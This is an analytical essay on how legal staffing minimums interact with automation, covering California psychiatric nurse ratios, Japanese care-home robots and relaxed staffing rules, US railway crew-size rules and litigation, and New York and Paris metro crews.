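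California's emergency nurse-staffing rules for acute psychiatric hospitals took effect on 1 June 2026. The California Hospital Association (2025) described the draft as requiring at least one licensed nurse for every six adult patients, the same ratio that applies to psychiatric units in general hospitals. Watkins and Stone (2026) explain in *California Enacts Mandatory Nurse-to-Patient Staffing Ratios for Acute Psychiatric Hospitals* that the state had planned to start on 31 January but postponed the rules after hospitals warned that more than 800 beds would close immediately.

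The hospitals hired more than 1,000 nurses before the deadline, but psychiatric hospitals in at least four counties still closed beds in the first week. Those counties lost an average of 15 per cent of their psychiatric beds, and Contra Costa County lost 29 per cent. The association put the statewide cost of compliance at $145.2 million, including $107.7 million for pay and benefits.

The hospital association opposes parts of the rules, so its cost estimate needs independent checking. The early closures are close to the 14 per cent that Raja found in general hospitals, but they may have a different cause. The association says the rules did not allow for the training nurses need before working in psychiatric hospitals. If training is the main obstacle, the beds should reopen as recruits finish it. If the beds are still closed in a few years, cost is the more likely explanation, as it was in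 the general hospitals.

The hiring shows that the psychiatric ratios are forcing many hospitals to add staff. Twenty-five hospitals, with 40 per cent of the state's psychiatric capacity, had reported needing 910 more full-time staff, including 585 registered nurses. The California Nurses Association, a union, also wants support staff protected from layoffs while hospitals adjust to the rules. It evidently expects some managers to pay for nurses by cutting jobs that the ratios do not cover.

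### The price of breaking the rule

For most of the period that researchers have studied, California had no specific fines for breaking the ratios, but hospitals mostly complied. In 2006 only seven of the 212 hospitals in Raja's sample fell short on average over the year, though more must have done so on particular shifts. Raja suggests that hospitals complied because they feared bad publicity. In 2020 the state introduced fines of $15,000 for a first violation and $30,000 for each later one.

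Senate Bill 596 made the fines add up faster from January 2026. Violations on separate days now count as separate violations, and an understaffed night shift that runs past midnight counts as two, according to *AFL 26-04* (2026), a letter to hospitals from the California Department of Public Health. Watkins and Stone write that the law also raised the maximum penalties, but the standard fines they list are the same as those introduced in 2020. A hospital that breaks the ratio for a week for the first time could now owe $195,000, where it might previously have owed $15,000.

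Such fines make it hard to profit by ignoring the ratio. On the invented ward, a nursing post costs $600,000 a year, or about $1,640 a day. A manager who left the sixth post empty would save $1,640 a day but risk a fine of $30,000 a day after the first. This would save money on average only if the chance of a fine on any day were below about one in 18.

A hospital can avoid the fine if it could neither predict nor control the change in its staffing needs, acted promptly, and used up its on-call list. Senate Bill 596 limits that list to nurses already scheduled to be on call or to cover shortages. Phoning off-duty staff after someone calls in sick doesn't meet this condition. The rule therefore gives hospitals a reason to keep nurses in reserve as well as on the ward, and a monitoring system can't replace them.

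### Will the ratios last?

Supporters defend the ratios as a protection for patients, so the laws' survival could depend on whether patients benefit. The evidence is mixed. *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2012) found that hospitals below the legal minimum added nurses, but their patients' outcomes did not improve more than outcomes at other hospitals. The California HealthCare Foundation also found no clear change in length of stay or patient safety.

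Raja looked at a longer period and found that heart attack patients' stays in the affected hospitals became 5 per cent shorter. The share who returned within 30 days did not rise, so the hospitals do not seem to have sent people home too soon. The effect grew over the first three years, which Raja explains by new nurses learning on the job. Many earlier studies ended in 2006, perhaps too soon to detect it. Deaths in hospital did not change significantly, and a result for heart attacks may not apply to other patients.

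The ratios have nevertheless lasted for more than 22 years. They survived lawsuits from hospitals and the governor's attempt to suspend the stricter ward ratio, and the state has extended them to psychiatric hospitals. Their political support seems to depend little on studies of patient outcomes. The state did relax them during the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals had too many patients.

Better technology could weaken or strengthen the case for the ratios. All these studies measured the value of an additional nurse with the equipment of the time. A monitor that reliably detected when a patient was getting worse could make that nurse less necessary, or more useful if its warnings came early enough for someone to act on them. Researchers would have to repeat the outcome studies on wards with the new equipment to find out which happens.

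Hospitals may find it easier to win exceptions to the ratios than to get them repealed, and the night shift is a likely place to start. Managers told the California HealthCare Foundation that the ratios required more nurses at night than patients needed. In 2026, psychiatric hospitals made a similar argument about sleeping patients, but the state left a proposal for lower night staffing out of its emergency rules. The state still has to write permanent rules, and a system that could safely watch sleeping patients would strengthen the hospitals' argument.

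## What happens when care homes with staffing minimums adopt robots?

The Californian studies collected detailed data on nurses but very little on machines. In Japan, researchers have surveyed hundreds of care homes about both their robots and their staff. Japanese law requires these homes to have at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents.

Japan's government wants care homes to use robots because the homes cannot find enough workers. Care work has about twice as many vacancies per applicant as the average Japanese job, and recent estimates put the shortage at 570,000 workers by 2040. The official definition of a robot is a machine that senses, decides and acts. The most common kind in care homes is a monitor that alerts staff when a resident has got out of bed or fallen. Others help staff lift residents, or help residents walk or bathe.

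### Robots bought with subsidies

Homes with robots tend to be larger and are more likely to have a personnel manager, so a simple comparison with other homes could mistake the effects of size and management for the effect of robots. To address this, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) uses regional differences in robot subsidies. From 2015, Japan's prefectural governments could offer to pay part of the price of a robot, typically half, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000). By 2017, their plans ranged from subsidising no robots to subsidising more than one per home. Homes in prefectures with more generous plans were more likely to have robots. The study uses these plans as an instrumental variable, which isolates the robots' effect on staffing if the plans affected staffing only by putting robots into homes.

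The researchers applied the method to 857 homes from a national survey in 2017, when 26 per cent of the homes had a robot:

| Type of staff | Number in the average home | Estimated effect of having robots |
|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 42 | +28% |
| Nurses | 8 | +39% |
| All staff | 80 | +26% |
| Care workers on flexible contracts | About 12 | Roughly doubled |
| Nurses on flexible contracts | About 2.5 | +78% |

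All of the increase was among staff on flexible contracts, who often work part-time and have fewer benefits. The estimates for regular employees were slightly negative but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. About a third of the homes reported trouble keeping staff, and robots made a home less likely to report it.

It is hard to believe that a few subsidised bed monitors led the average home to hire about 20 more people. The homes were nearly full, the government fixed their prices, and their revenue did not grow significantly faster with robots, so it is unclear how they would have paid the extra staff. A simple comparison that does not use the subsidy method shows only 3 to 8 per cent more staff in homes with robots. The researchers suggest that this figure is too low because homes with the worst hiring problems may be the ones that buy robots.

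Part-time work probably explains some of the increase. The survey counted people, not hours, so a home that replaced one full-time worker with two half-time workers would appear to have added staff. Eggleston and colleagues accept that the total amount of work may not have changed.

The findings have also changed between versions of the study. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021) reported that robots reduced the monthly pay of regular nurses, perhaps because monitors reduced their night work. The 2026 abstract leaves this out. An abstract for a talk at Stanford HAI, a research institute, reported little effect on total staffing and higher turnover among regular care workers. All three versions found a shift towards flexible contracts, so that result looks firmer than the increase in total jobs.

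### The same homes two years apart

The same three researchers ran their own surveys in early 2020 and 2022 to see how homes changed as they added robots. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) found that employment and staff retention rose with the number of robots, but by much less than in the subsidy study. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a think tank, they put the increase in employment at 0.24 per cent for every 10 per cent more robots. In a home with 80 staff, that is about a fifth of one job.

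Monitoring robots had the strongest association with jobs. The average home had 7.7 of them in 2020, and a home that doubled that number had about 1.2 more care workers or nurses. Robots took over a larger share of some tasks, such as lifting, while care workers spent more of their effort on tasks that need a human touch. In homes with more robots, residents had fewer bedsores and staff restrained them less often, but robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls.

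This study did not use the subsidies, so it can't show that the robots caused the hiring. An expanding home might buy monitors and hire staff at the same time. Homes that added monitoring or lifting robots also cared for more residents and had longer waiting lists, so they may have hired some of the new staff to care for the additional residents.

### Did the ratio protect the jobs?

Eggleston and colleagues concluded that the legal staffing ratio was "not binding on average". The law allowed three residents per care worker or nurse, but the long-stay homes in their survey had 1.2 and the rehabilitation homes had 1.5. If the law had forced homes to keep workers they no longer needed, robots would have left staff numbers unchanged. Eggleston and colleagues instead attribute the results to lighter work and better retention.

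These averages make homes look better staffed than they were, because they count a part-time worker as a whole person. Japan's health ministry (厚生労働省) reports more residents per worker for 2023 in *特定施設等における人員配置基準の特例的な柔軟化等について* (2025), a set of slides on the staffing rules. Long-stay homes had 2.0 residents per worker, rehabilitation homes had 2.2, and a group of mostly private homes had 2.6. Staffing in this last group is fairly close to the legal minimum. A home with 60 residents and the group's average staffing would have 23 workers, and the law requires 20.

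The law is more likely to have protected jobs at night. Long-stay homes have a separate night minimum, such as two workers for 26 to 60 residents. Monitors save much of their labour at night, when staff would otherwise walk round checking on sleeping residents. A home with plenty of staff overall could still be unable to reduce its night shift, and the surveys' overall staffing figures would not show this.

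### A minimum that falls when a home buys machines

Japan has since reduced the night minimum for long-stay homes that use monitors. The ministry summarised the change, made in fiscal 2021, in 厚生労働省's *第233回介護給付費分科会でのご意見を踏まえた審議報告記載事項の見直し案* (2023), a draft of later reforms. A home qualifies if it has a monitor at every bed, gives all its night staff headsets or similar devices, and tries out the arrangement for at least three months:

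| Residents | Ordinary night minimum | Minimum with monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 | 1 | 1 |
| 26 to 60 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 61 to 80 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 81 to 100 | 4 | 3.2 |

A minimum of 1.6 workers lets a home employ one person for the whole night and a second for 60 per cent of it. However good the monitors are, at least one person must always be present, or two if the home has more than 60 residents.

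The government next relaxed the main staffing ratio. In December 2021 SOMPO Care, a large operator of care homes, had proposed that homes with advanced technology be allowed fewer staff than the law required. *高齢者施設における人員配置基準の特例的な柔軟化に関する検討状況* (2023), by the government's deregulation council (規制改革推進会議), describes how the government took up the proposal. The cabinet ordered a review in June 2022, the health ministry ran trials in 17 homes, and the rule changed in fiscal 2024. The change applies only to the mostly private group of homes, which may now have 0.9 workers for every three residents instead of one, so a home with 60 residents needs 18 workers instead of 20.

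The conditions are demanding. A home must put monitors in every room, give every care worker a headset or similar device, use software for care records, and divide tasks sensibly among its staff. It must then run a trial for at least three months while keeping to the ordinary ratio, so at first it pays for both the machines and the workers. A committee that includes care staff has to check the results, which must show that:

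- care workers spend a larger share of their time on direct care;
- their total hours and overtime have fallen;
- their stress has not risen;
- residents' wellbeing has not got worse.

The home must also have staff living nearby who can come in during an emergency, and it must keep visiting residents who need to be seen in person. It may not reduce staffing below the level its trial supported, and it must report its results at least once a year.

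Some of these safeguards became stricter late in the process. The ministry's draft of 11 December 2023, already revised after comments from its advisory committee on care fees, ruled out only a marked decline in residents' wellbeing. A week later, the text ruled out any decline caused by the changes. Members of the deregulation council's working group wanted to loosen the rules by extending the lower ratio to long-stay homes, but the ministry insisted on separate trials for each type of home first.

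Care homes have more financial reason to automate if adopting technology lowers their staffing minimum. For example, a hypothetical home with 60 residents might employ the minimum of 20 workers at 4 million yen each per year, and the technology required to qualify for a lower minimum might cost 5 million yen a year. Under a fixed ratio, the home could not cut any of those jobs, so buying the technology would lose it 5 million yen a year. Under the new rule, it could cut two jobs and save 8 million yen in wages, for a net gain of 3 million yen a year.

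The same rule also limits how many jobs a machine can replace. Even if better technology let 15 workers run the home, the law would still require 18. A home that only wants to qualify for the lower ratio also has no reason to buy a labour-saving machine that isn't on the ministry's list. The American rule for train crews is more open-ended, since it lets a railway use one person if that is at least as safe and doesn't list the equipment the railway must use.

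### Why so few homes use it

According to the health ministry, only nine homes, belonging to three operators, were using the lower ratio by the end of November 2025. About 6,380 homes of the eligible type were open that April, according to a later ministry paper, 厚生労働省's *特定施設入居者生活介護・地域密着型特定施設入居者生活介護* (2026), so about one in 700 was using the lower ratio.

Paperwork alone can't explain why hardly any homes used the lower ratio. The ministry also pays a bonus to homes that use the same three kinds of technology and can show shorter hours without worse care, and it requires very similar evidence. In October 2025, 513 of these homes claimed the bonus, so hundreds could evidently install the equipment and document the results.

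Most homes probably had no use for the looser ratio. With an average of 2.6 residents per worker, they could already cut staff without breaking the old rule, and many had vacancies they would have been glad to fill. The trials before the reform suggest this too. Twelve of the 17 homes went from 2.49 to 2.88 residents per worker, which is about 14 per cent fewer staff per resident. The other five went from 2.73 to 2.86. Only six homes ended up with more than three residents per worker, so the other 11 could have made the same changes under the old ratio.

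These trials also show that technology can reduce staffing in care homes, although the surveys might suggest otherwise. SOMPO Care used bathing equipment that needed one worker instead of two, and beds that automatically turned residents, which staff had previously done every two hours. But the company also moved jobs such as making beds and serving meals from care workers to lower-skilled assistants. If the assistants did not count towards the ratio, some of the apparent reduction in staffing came from using them rather than machines. The trials also had no comparison group, and the operators had volunteered to take part.

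The lower ratio could become much more important. The government and prefectures now pay four-fifths of the cost of eligible technology, under a 22 billion yen programme described in 厚生労働省's *介護現場の生産性向上等の推進* (2026). The official goal is to make care services at least 20 per cent more efficient by 2040. The ministry also aims to change staffing levels across the three main types of home by 33.2 per cent between 2023 and 2040. If residents per worker increased by that much in the private homes, the average would rise from 2.6 to about 3.5. Even the new rule allows only 3.3, so the government would have to relax it again or miss its target in those homes.

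### What residents get

The ministry continued its trials in fiscal 2024, this time including one long-stay home. Residents per worker there rose from 2.7 to 3.0, partly because some staff had quit or gone on leave. The home's managers said the technology helped them maintain the standard of care and avoid a large increase in overtime. A home that buys machines to help its staff can therefore end up using them to replace workers who leave, if it finds that it can manage without filling the vacancies.

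In that home, direct care rose from 258 to 277 minutes of each worker's eight-hour day, while time spent on rounds and records fell. But each worker also had more residents to look after, and dividing the minutes by the number of residents per worker suggests that direct care per resident fell by about 3 per cent. The first survey covered only 17 workers and the last only 14, so this fall could easily be due to chance.

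The calculation shows a weakness in the test for the lower ratio. A home has to show that its workers spend a larger share of their time on care, but it can do that while giving each resident less care time. The checks on residents' wellbeing are supposed to catch any harm. A direct requirement to maintain care time per resident would be stricter, but it would also rule out machines that let staff do the same task in less time.

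### Minimums for American nursing homes

American states have raised their minimums without allowing lower ones for homes that adopt technology, as Japan does, at least in the cases that Bowblis and Hyer studied. They found that homes then employed fewer cleaners and kitchen staff, which is almost the opposite of what happened in the Japanese trials. A Japanese home that wants a lower ratio has reason to move chores from care workers to assistants, whereas an American home that has to employ more nursing staff has reason to give those staff more of the chores. The American home might also have less reason to buy a robot that carries meal trays, because it already has to pay people who could carry them. This is an inference, since the study measured staff and not equipment.

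The 2024 federal staffing minimum would have been a much larger test, but nursing homes never had to meet it. A court, Congress and finally the agency that wrote it had undone it by December 2025.

Staffing in those years therefore can't show how a strong national minimum would affect automation. The rule might have influenced some decisions while its future was uncertain. An owner who expected it to survive had a reason to recruit nurses early and to avoid paying for technology whose main benefit was replacing them. That expectation would have proved wrong within two years, and the owner would have passed up technology that might have lasted ten years.

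## Did crew rules keep workers on trains?

Crew rules on US railways lasted for decades, unlike the federal staffing minimum for nursing homes. In 1937 the railways agreed with the firemen's union to put a fireman on diesel locomotives, and three decades later thousands of firemen still worked on them.

Steam locomotives needed a fireman to feed the fire, but diesels, which hauled more than 97 per cent of American rail freight by the 1960s, did not. A presidential commission found in 1962 that firemen on diesels spent over 90 per cent of their time as lookouts on the left side of the cab. They also checked the engines and could relieve the engineer (train driver). Most freight trains already had a brakeman in the cab who could keep the same lookout.

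### The 1963 award

In August 1963 Congress ordered the railways and the unions into arbitration to prevent a national strike. It had never imposed arbitration in peacetime before, according to Time magazine. Diesel freight and yard engines had 33,000 firemen by the magazine's count. The arbitrators decided that the railways could do without 90 per cent of these posts and should keep the rest for unusual situations.

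They did not let the railways dismiss everyone at once. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Bangor and Aroostock R. Co. v. Brotherhood of Loc. F. & E* (1966) describes how a fireman's protection depended on length of service:

| Years of service | Protection |
|---|---|
| Ten or more | Kept the post until death, retirement, resignation or dismissal for misconduct |
| Two to ten | Kept the post unless the railway offered a comparable job, guaranteed for five years; anyone who refused the offer could lose the post, with severance pay |
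| Less than two | Could lose the post, with severance pay |

The award took effect in January 1964 and expired at the end of March 1966. In those 26 months the railways shed about 18,000 firemen and paid about $36 million in severance. Another 1,200 or so employees accepted other jobs under the award. Many of the 18,000 were probably junior men whom the railways paid to leave. The court described the process as attrition, but retirements and resignations alone could hardly have removed more than half the firemen that quickly.

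When the award expired, the union argued that the old rules applied again and that the railways should fill each post as its holder left. The court disagreed, ruling that the railways did not have to fill vacancies but could not use the expired award to dismiss anyone else. From then on, the railways could cut the remaining posts only through attrition. A national agreement in 1972 settled the dispute on much the same terms.

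### How many posts, and for how long?

If 90 per cent of the 33,000 firemen were unnecessary, the 1937 agreement was keeping about 29,700 posts by 1963. The total work it preserved depends on how quickly that number had grown. If it rose steadily from zero in 1937 to 29,700 in January 1964, the average was 14,850 posts over 27 years, or about 400,000 years of work. Most diesels arrived after the Second World War, so starting the count in 1945 may be more realistic. That gives about 280,000 years of work over 19 years.

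On these assumptions, the average unnecessary post had lasted about 10 to 14 years when the award took effect. Another 11,700 or so posts were still filled when it expired, if the railways kept the full 10 per cent the arbitrators allowed.

These figures probably overstate the agreement's effect. Without it, the railways would still have needed time to fit safety devices, and the union could have gone on strike to keep the firemen. The arbitrators' figure of 90 per cent was also a judgement about safety that the union rejected.

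At an assumed $7,000 a year each, 29,700 firemen would have cost the railways about $208 million a year. On the same assumption, the 18,000 departures would have saved $126 million a year, enough to recover the $36 million in severance in less than four months. By the mid-1970s, estimates of what restrictive work rules of every kind cost the railways ranged from $500 million to $1 billion a year.

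The agreement does not seem to have slowed the adoption of diesels. A diesel could pull more than a steam engine at low speeds and needed much less servicing, so a railway gained from buying one even if it still had to pay a fireman. In the hypothetical hospital ward, by contrast, the monitoring system was worth buying only if the hospital could cut nurses. The agreement may even have helped diesels spread by giving the union less reason to fight them, much as keeping posts with no work to do led the Pacific dockworkers to accept pouring grain.

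### Full-crew laws

"Full-crew" laws in several states also protected some firemen by setting a minimum crew for trains within state borders. The Supreme Court held that the 1963 award did not override these laws, so a railway could run a train without a fireman in one state but need one on the same train in the next.

The railways campaigned against these laws. Voters repealed California's law in 1964 and Washington's in 1966. Arkansas kept its law until a vote in 1972, eight years after the award took effect.

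A state full-crew law could protect firemen's jobs for some time after its repeal. The D.C. Circuit's *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969) explains that the arbitrators had no authority over crews in states with full-crew laws. If a state repealed its law after the arbitrators' award had expired, a railway could no longer use the award to remove firemen there and had to start new negotiations.

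Under the award in the same case, a railway could remove the fireman from a yard engine only if the engine had a working dead-man control, which stops the engine if the driver collapses. Galveston Wharves, a port railway in Texas with five yard crews, ordered the controls early in 1965 but did not finish installing them until December 1966, after the award had expired. In January 1967 it announced that it would abolish four firemen's jobs the next day. The court allowed this because the award had already settled that the railway could cut the jobs once the controls worked.

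The firemen at Galveston kept their jobs for almost two extra years because of late deliveries and faulty equipment. Requiring equipment to work before jobs are cut protects workers only until it does, whereas a full-crew law protected them however well the equipment worked.

The union had warned that trains would be less safe without firemen, but the accident figures do not show whether it was right. Train accidents per million train-miles rose from 5.4 in 1964 to 12.8 in 1974, while deaths and injuries per million train-miles fell from 11.0 to 10.0. Railways were also spending less on track maintenance over this period. They had to report any accident that did more than $750 of damage, so inflation alone would have raised the count. The statistics did not record whether a fireman had been in the cab.

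### From five people to two

The average American train had a crew of about five in the 1960s and two in the 1990s, according to figures that the Eleventh Circuit took from the regulator's account. The conductor and the engineer remained, but most brakemen's jobs disappeared, as the firemen's did. Crew rules therefore delayed the cuts but did not stop crews from shrinking by about 60 per cent.

Train crews lost a somewhat smaller share of their jobs than other railway workers. Between 1947 and the mid-1970s, their numbers fell by 45 per cent, from about 290,000 to 161,000, while employment in the rest of the industry fell by 56 per cent, from about 1.06 million to 465,000. Crew rules may explain part of the difference, but diesel locomotives also eliminated a lot of repair-shop work, which would have widened the gap even without the rules.

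Railways also ran fewer and longer trains, as one would expect when each train needs a fixed number of workers. Critics in the 1970s blamed crew rules for this and complained that less frequent trains made deliveries slower and less reliable. Railways also built automated yards, which sort wagons with fewer workers. So rules that protected jobs on each train may have reduced the number of trains and encouraged automation elsewhere.

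Train length is now one argument for keeping a second crew member. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) notes that some trains are nearly three miles long and says this makes them harder to operate safely. If crew minimums helped make trains longer, they also helped create this argument.

### How the 2024 rule works

Until 2024 no federal regulation set a minimum crew size. The present rule requires two people by default, normally an engineer who drives and a conductor who manages the train, talks to dispatchers and deals with problems. It leaves out some tourist and passenger trains, trains driven by remote control, and certain loading and unloading operations. Other freight railways may use one person under these conditions:

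| Railway and cargo | What it must do to use one person |
|---|---|
| Small or regional railway that had run one-person trains for at least two years before June 2024 | Notify the regulator; it may go on carrying hazardous materials |
| Small or regional railway starting one-person trains without hazardous materials | Notify the regulator |
| Small or regional railway starting to carry hazardous materials with one person | Get special approval |
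| Large railway, any cargo | Get special approval |

Even the railways that only have to give notice must adopt rules for communicating with the lone engineer and for responding to accidents. They must also fit an alerter, which sounds alarms and then brakes the train if the engineer stops touching the controls. The 1963 arbitrators relied on the dead-man control for the same purpose.

To get special approval, a railway must show that a one-person crew would be "as safe or safer than" a two-person crew. It has to identify each hazard, assess the risk and explain how it would reduce that risk. The regulator then takes public comments for 60 days and normally decides within 120 days of receiving the petition. A railway that wins approval must report on safety every year.

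The rule specifies how many people must travel with the train but not exactly who they must be. BLET, the engineers' union, wants Congress to explicitly require a certified engineer and a certified conductor. Without that requirement, a railway could in principle keep two people on board while reducing the skill and pay of the second. Nurse ratios avoid much of this problem because they count only licensed nurses.

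The large railways already run all their main-line trains with at least two people, partly because of their union contracts, so the federal rule has changed little on those trains so far. Its future effect depends largely on whether, without the rule, the railways could negotiate the conductor out of those contracts.

### The regulator changes its mind twice

In July 2013 a crude oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions killed 47 people. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the crew size had contributed, but the accident led the American regulator to study crew size, and in 2016 it proposed a two-person minimum.

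In 2019 the Federal Railroad Administration dropped its proposal to set a minimum crew size for trains. Its *Train Crew Staffing* stated that no rule was "necessary or appropriate" for safety at that time. The agency had no reliable statistics showing that one-person trains were less safe, and it said a minimum would "unnecessarily impede the future of rail innovation and automation". It also tried to stop states from setting their own minimums.

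The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, threw out this decision in 2021. It reasoned that blocking state laws amounted to authorising one-person crews nationwide, and that missing data could not justify that either. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2022) again proposed a two-person minimum. The agency received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5 per cent of them in favour, and issued the final rule in April 2024.

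Six railways and two trade associations sued. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one in August 2026. By then the Trump administration was defending it, although the agency had dropped the earlier proposal during President Trump's first term. That reversal suggests that requiring a second crew member has support in both parties, which matters because a future regulator could try to repeal the rule.

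### Where the judges disagreed

Nobody had good evidence on whether a second crew member prevents accidents. The majority and the dissent mainly disagreed about what a regulator may do without such evidence.

Judge Robin Rosenbaum, writing for the majority, held that the agency did not have to wait for statistical proof, because serious train accidents are rare but can be catastrophic. The agency had pointed to longer trains and to the rate of accidents caused by human error, which rose about 41 per cent between 2013 and 2022. It also had research on how crew members work together and first-hand accounts from railway workers. One former engineer said that sounding the horn and bell failed to get a small child off the track, so the conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and got the child to move.

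Judge Elizabeth Branch replied in dissent that the agency had examined the same research in 2019 and found it insufficient. She argued that the agency had not shown that the accidents caused by human error were related to crew size, and that its figures on train length came from a study of 2008 to 2017, so they could not show what had changed since 2019. Branch also noted that the agency identified no accident in its final rule that a one-person crew had caused.

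The dissent's argument about the statistics is stronger than the majority's. A rise in human error on trains that nearly all had two people on board is poor evidence for requiring two people, and could even suggest that the second person does not help much. The majority has a stronger argument in the tasks that a lone engineer cannot do. For instance, when a train has to be left standing, one person must set hand brakes on the wagons and check that they will hold the train, while another stays at the controls.

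Better records would help. In 2016 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended that railways report how many people were in the controlling cab when an accident happened. The accident form already recorded how many were on the train. The 2024 rule could also produce useful data, because railways must report on the one-person trains approved under it. But small railways that need only give notice run simpler operations, so their safety records would be weak evidence about the safety of a three-mile train.

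### What does the second person cost?

The railways said the rule's largest cost was the money they could have saved by switching to one-person crews. The agency left those savings out of its cost estimate of $6.6 million over ten years, which was mainly for alerters, paperwork and risk assessments. It reasoned that a railway could avoid paying for a second person by winning approval to run trains with one-person crews.

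The majority accepted this, finding that the railways had offered no sound estimate of the lost savings and had only speculated that the agency would refuse their petitions. The agency's 2016 analysis had put the net cost of additional crew members at just $2.01 million over ten years. Branch answered that a railway must pay the second person while it waits for approval, and must keep paying if the agency refuses. At the hearing, the agency's lawyer had said that the agency expected two-person crews to remain the general rule.

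The dissent's economic argument is right on this point, because the savings a provider gives up are the main cost of any binding staffing floor. Even small savings could exceed the agency's total. The large railways employ many thousands of conductors, and keeping just ten additional ones for ten years would cost about $7 million, assuming $100,000 a year each and the 7 per cent discount rate used in the case.

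But the rule's true cost could still be close to zero if union contracts would have kept those conductors anyway. The agency should have estimated how many posts the rule itself was likely to preserve. Without that estimate, nobody can tell whether the rule costs little because it has little effect, or prevents a major change at high cost.

### Can automatic train control replace the conductor?

Large American railways now use positive train control, a system that can stop a train automatically. It is designed to prevent trains from colliding, derailing because of speeding, entering areas where people are working on the track, or running through a switch set the wrong way. These are among the errors a second person in the cab might otherwise catch.

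The agency identified eight safety tasks of a conductor that the system does not perform. It also pointed to outages and malfunctions, and said railways were still learning to use the system, which had only recently become mandatory. The majority found this a good reason for caution. Branch objected that the agency took its evidence of uncertainty from a 2009 report that it had already considered and rejected as a basis for a rule.

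The argument that railways have too little experience with automatic control will become weaker as they use it for longer, but the argument that it cannot do all of the conductor's tasks will still hold unless someone finds another way to do them. For example, automatic control cannot uncouple wagons to let an ambulance through a blocked crossing. To replace the conductor, a railway would need both automatic control and a way to get a person, or a capable robot, to the right part of the train.

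Removing the engineer as well would be harder. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements (New Technology and Automated Operations)* explains that no existing regulation explicitly requires a human operator, but that the agency wrote its regulations assuming a person would drive the train. In August 2023, for example, two small railways in Georgia, Georgia Central and Heart of Georgia, asked to test self-propelled freight vehicles that need no crew. The agency's reply (Federal Railroad Administration, 2025) covers 22 requests for waivers from its rules and one for an exemption from a statute. Repealing the crew minimum would have removed only a small part of that legal work.

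### The first requests for one-person crews

Georgia Central has also asked to run conventional trains with one person on board, as has First Coast Railroad. First Coast's petition is dated 8 May 2025, but the Federal Railroad Administration did not invite comments until 14 April 2026, according to its *Petitions for Special Approval of One-Person Train Crew Operations* (2026). That step took 11 months, although the whole process should normally take four. The agency appears not to have published a decision on either petition. Two petitions are too few to show whether the approval process is a real option or, as the large railways told the court, almost impossible to satisfy.

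Both railways would keep the conductor at first, but the conductor would follow the train by road, according to *Serious Concerns Raised as Two Short Lines Petition for One-Person Train Crews*, a statement from the conductors' union, SMART-TD. The number of workers per train would initially stay the same, and the savings would come later if one conductor could cover several trains. With one conductor for every two trains, for example, the railway would need three workers for those trains instead of four.

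A conductor in a road vehicle might reach the last wagon of a three-mile train much sooner than one in the cab, who would need about an hour to walk there. This advantage disappears on a short train or where no road runs beside the track.

SMART-TD objects that the petitions do not specify how close the conductor must stay or what happens if traffic or bad weather interferes. It also asks how a conductor would drive safely while using the railway's radio. The union points out that an alerter helps only after the engineer has stopped responding, whereas a colleague in the cab can prevent a mistake. *Georgia Central Petition for One Person Train Crew Operations*, comments from TTD, a federation of transport unions, adds that the railway wants to replace the conductor for no better reason than "potential operational efficiency".

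Efficiency is a legitimate reason to cut crews if safety does not suffer, and the railways have a serious argument that it also protects rail jobs. Trains compete for freight with lorries, which may soon need no driver. If railways must still keep two people on each train, they could lose traffic and eventually crew jobs. A study the railways submitted makes this case, though it assumes a two-person crew with no exceptions. The unions can answer that the savings may go to shareholders while people living beside the track bear the additional risk. A trial comparing response times with the conductor on the road and in the cab would help settle the safety question.

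If the agency approves these petitions, state laws may not block them. The 2024 rule is meant to override state crew minimums so that railways do not face a different requirement in each state. The 1963 award, by contrast, left state full-crew laws in place, which gave firemen in some states extra years of work. Replacing stricter state laws with a federal rule makes the second crew member's job depend much more on one regulator.

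### Subway crews in New York

Most New York subway trains also have a crew of two, an operator who drives and a conductor who works the doors. Their union's contract with the transit authority protects this arrangement, so it can continue even where the equipment no longer requires two people. In 2005 the authority tried one-person trains on the L line, where it was installing automatic train control, but an arbitrator ruled that running them broke the contract.

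The union wanted firmer protection, and the state legislature passed a bill to require two-person crews. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in December 2025. The contract still applied, so the veto did not remove any conductors, but it left the authority free to bargain for smaller crews.

New York University researchers compiled data on metro lines around the world and found that only about 6 per cent had two operators. One-person operation is evidently practical on many kinds of line, so the contract probably makes New York's transit authority employ conductors it would otherwise do without. Those conductors may still be useful, because New York's trains are long and some of its platforms are curved, which makes it harder for a driver to see every door. Cameras and screens can partly solve this problem, but the authority would have to install and maintain them.

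### How Paris removed its drivers

Other cities have gone further and run trains with nobody in the cab. Many of these lines were driverless from the start, so they had no drivers to displace. Line 1 of the Paris metro is a more useful comparison because it opened in 1900 and had drivers for more than a century.

The operator, RATP, introduced driverless trains on the line in November 2011 and completed the change in December 2012. The line stayed open, and trains with and without drivers shared the track for about a year. RATP had run Line 14 without drivers since opening it in 1998, so it did not have to show for the first time that driverless trains worked on one of its busiest routes.

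The metro's physical conditions made automation easier. Its trains run on a closed track with no road crossings, and RATP fitted doors along the platform edges to keep passengers off the rails, so the driver became much less important as a lookout. Platform doors cannot remove the same hazards for American freight trains, which cross public roads and may stop miles from the nearest station.

RATP was also able to move the drivers to other lines or train them for other jobs, including supervising the automated trains, instead of dismissing them. The 1963 award gave senior firemen comparable protection, but a large metro with many other lines could offer its drivers similar work. As on the American railways, protecting the current workers did not preserve their posts for successors.

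New York could probably offer its conductors a similar deal, and job protections attached to federal transit grants might require it to offer something anyway. But the two cities face different obstacles. New York's next step is one-person trains, which need cameras, training and a new contract, so labour rules are the main barrier. Driverless trains would also need new signals on many lines and some way to keep people off the track at hundreds of old stations. Even if the union agreed to give up both crew members, most New York trains would still need a driver for many years.

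## Does protecting a budget protect the workers it pays for?

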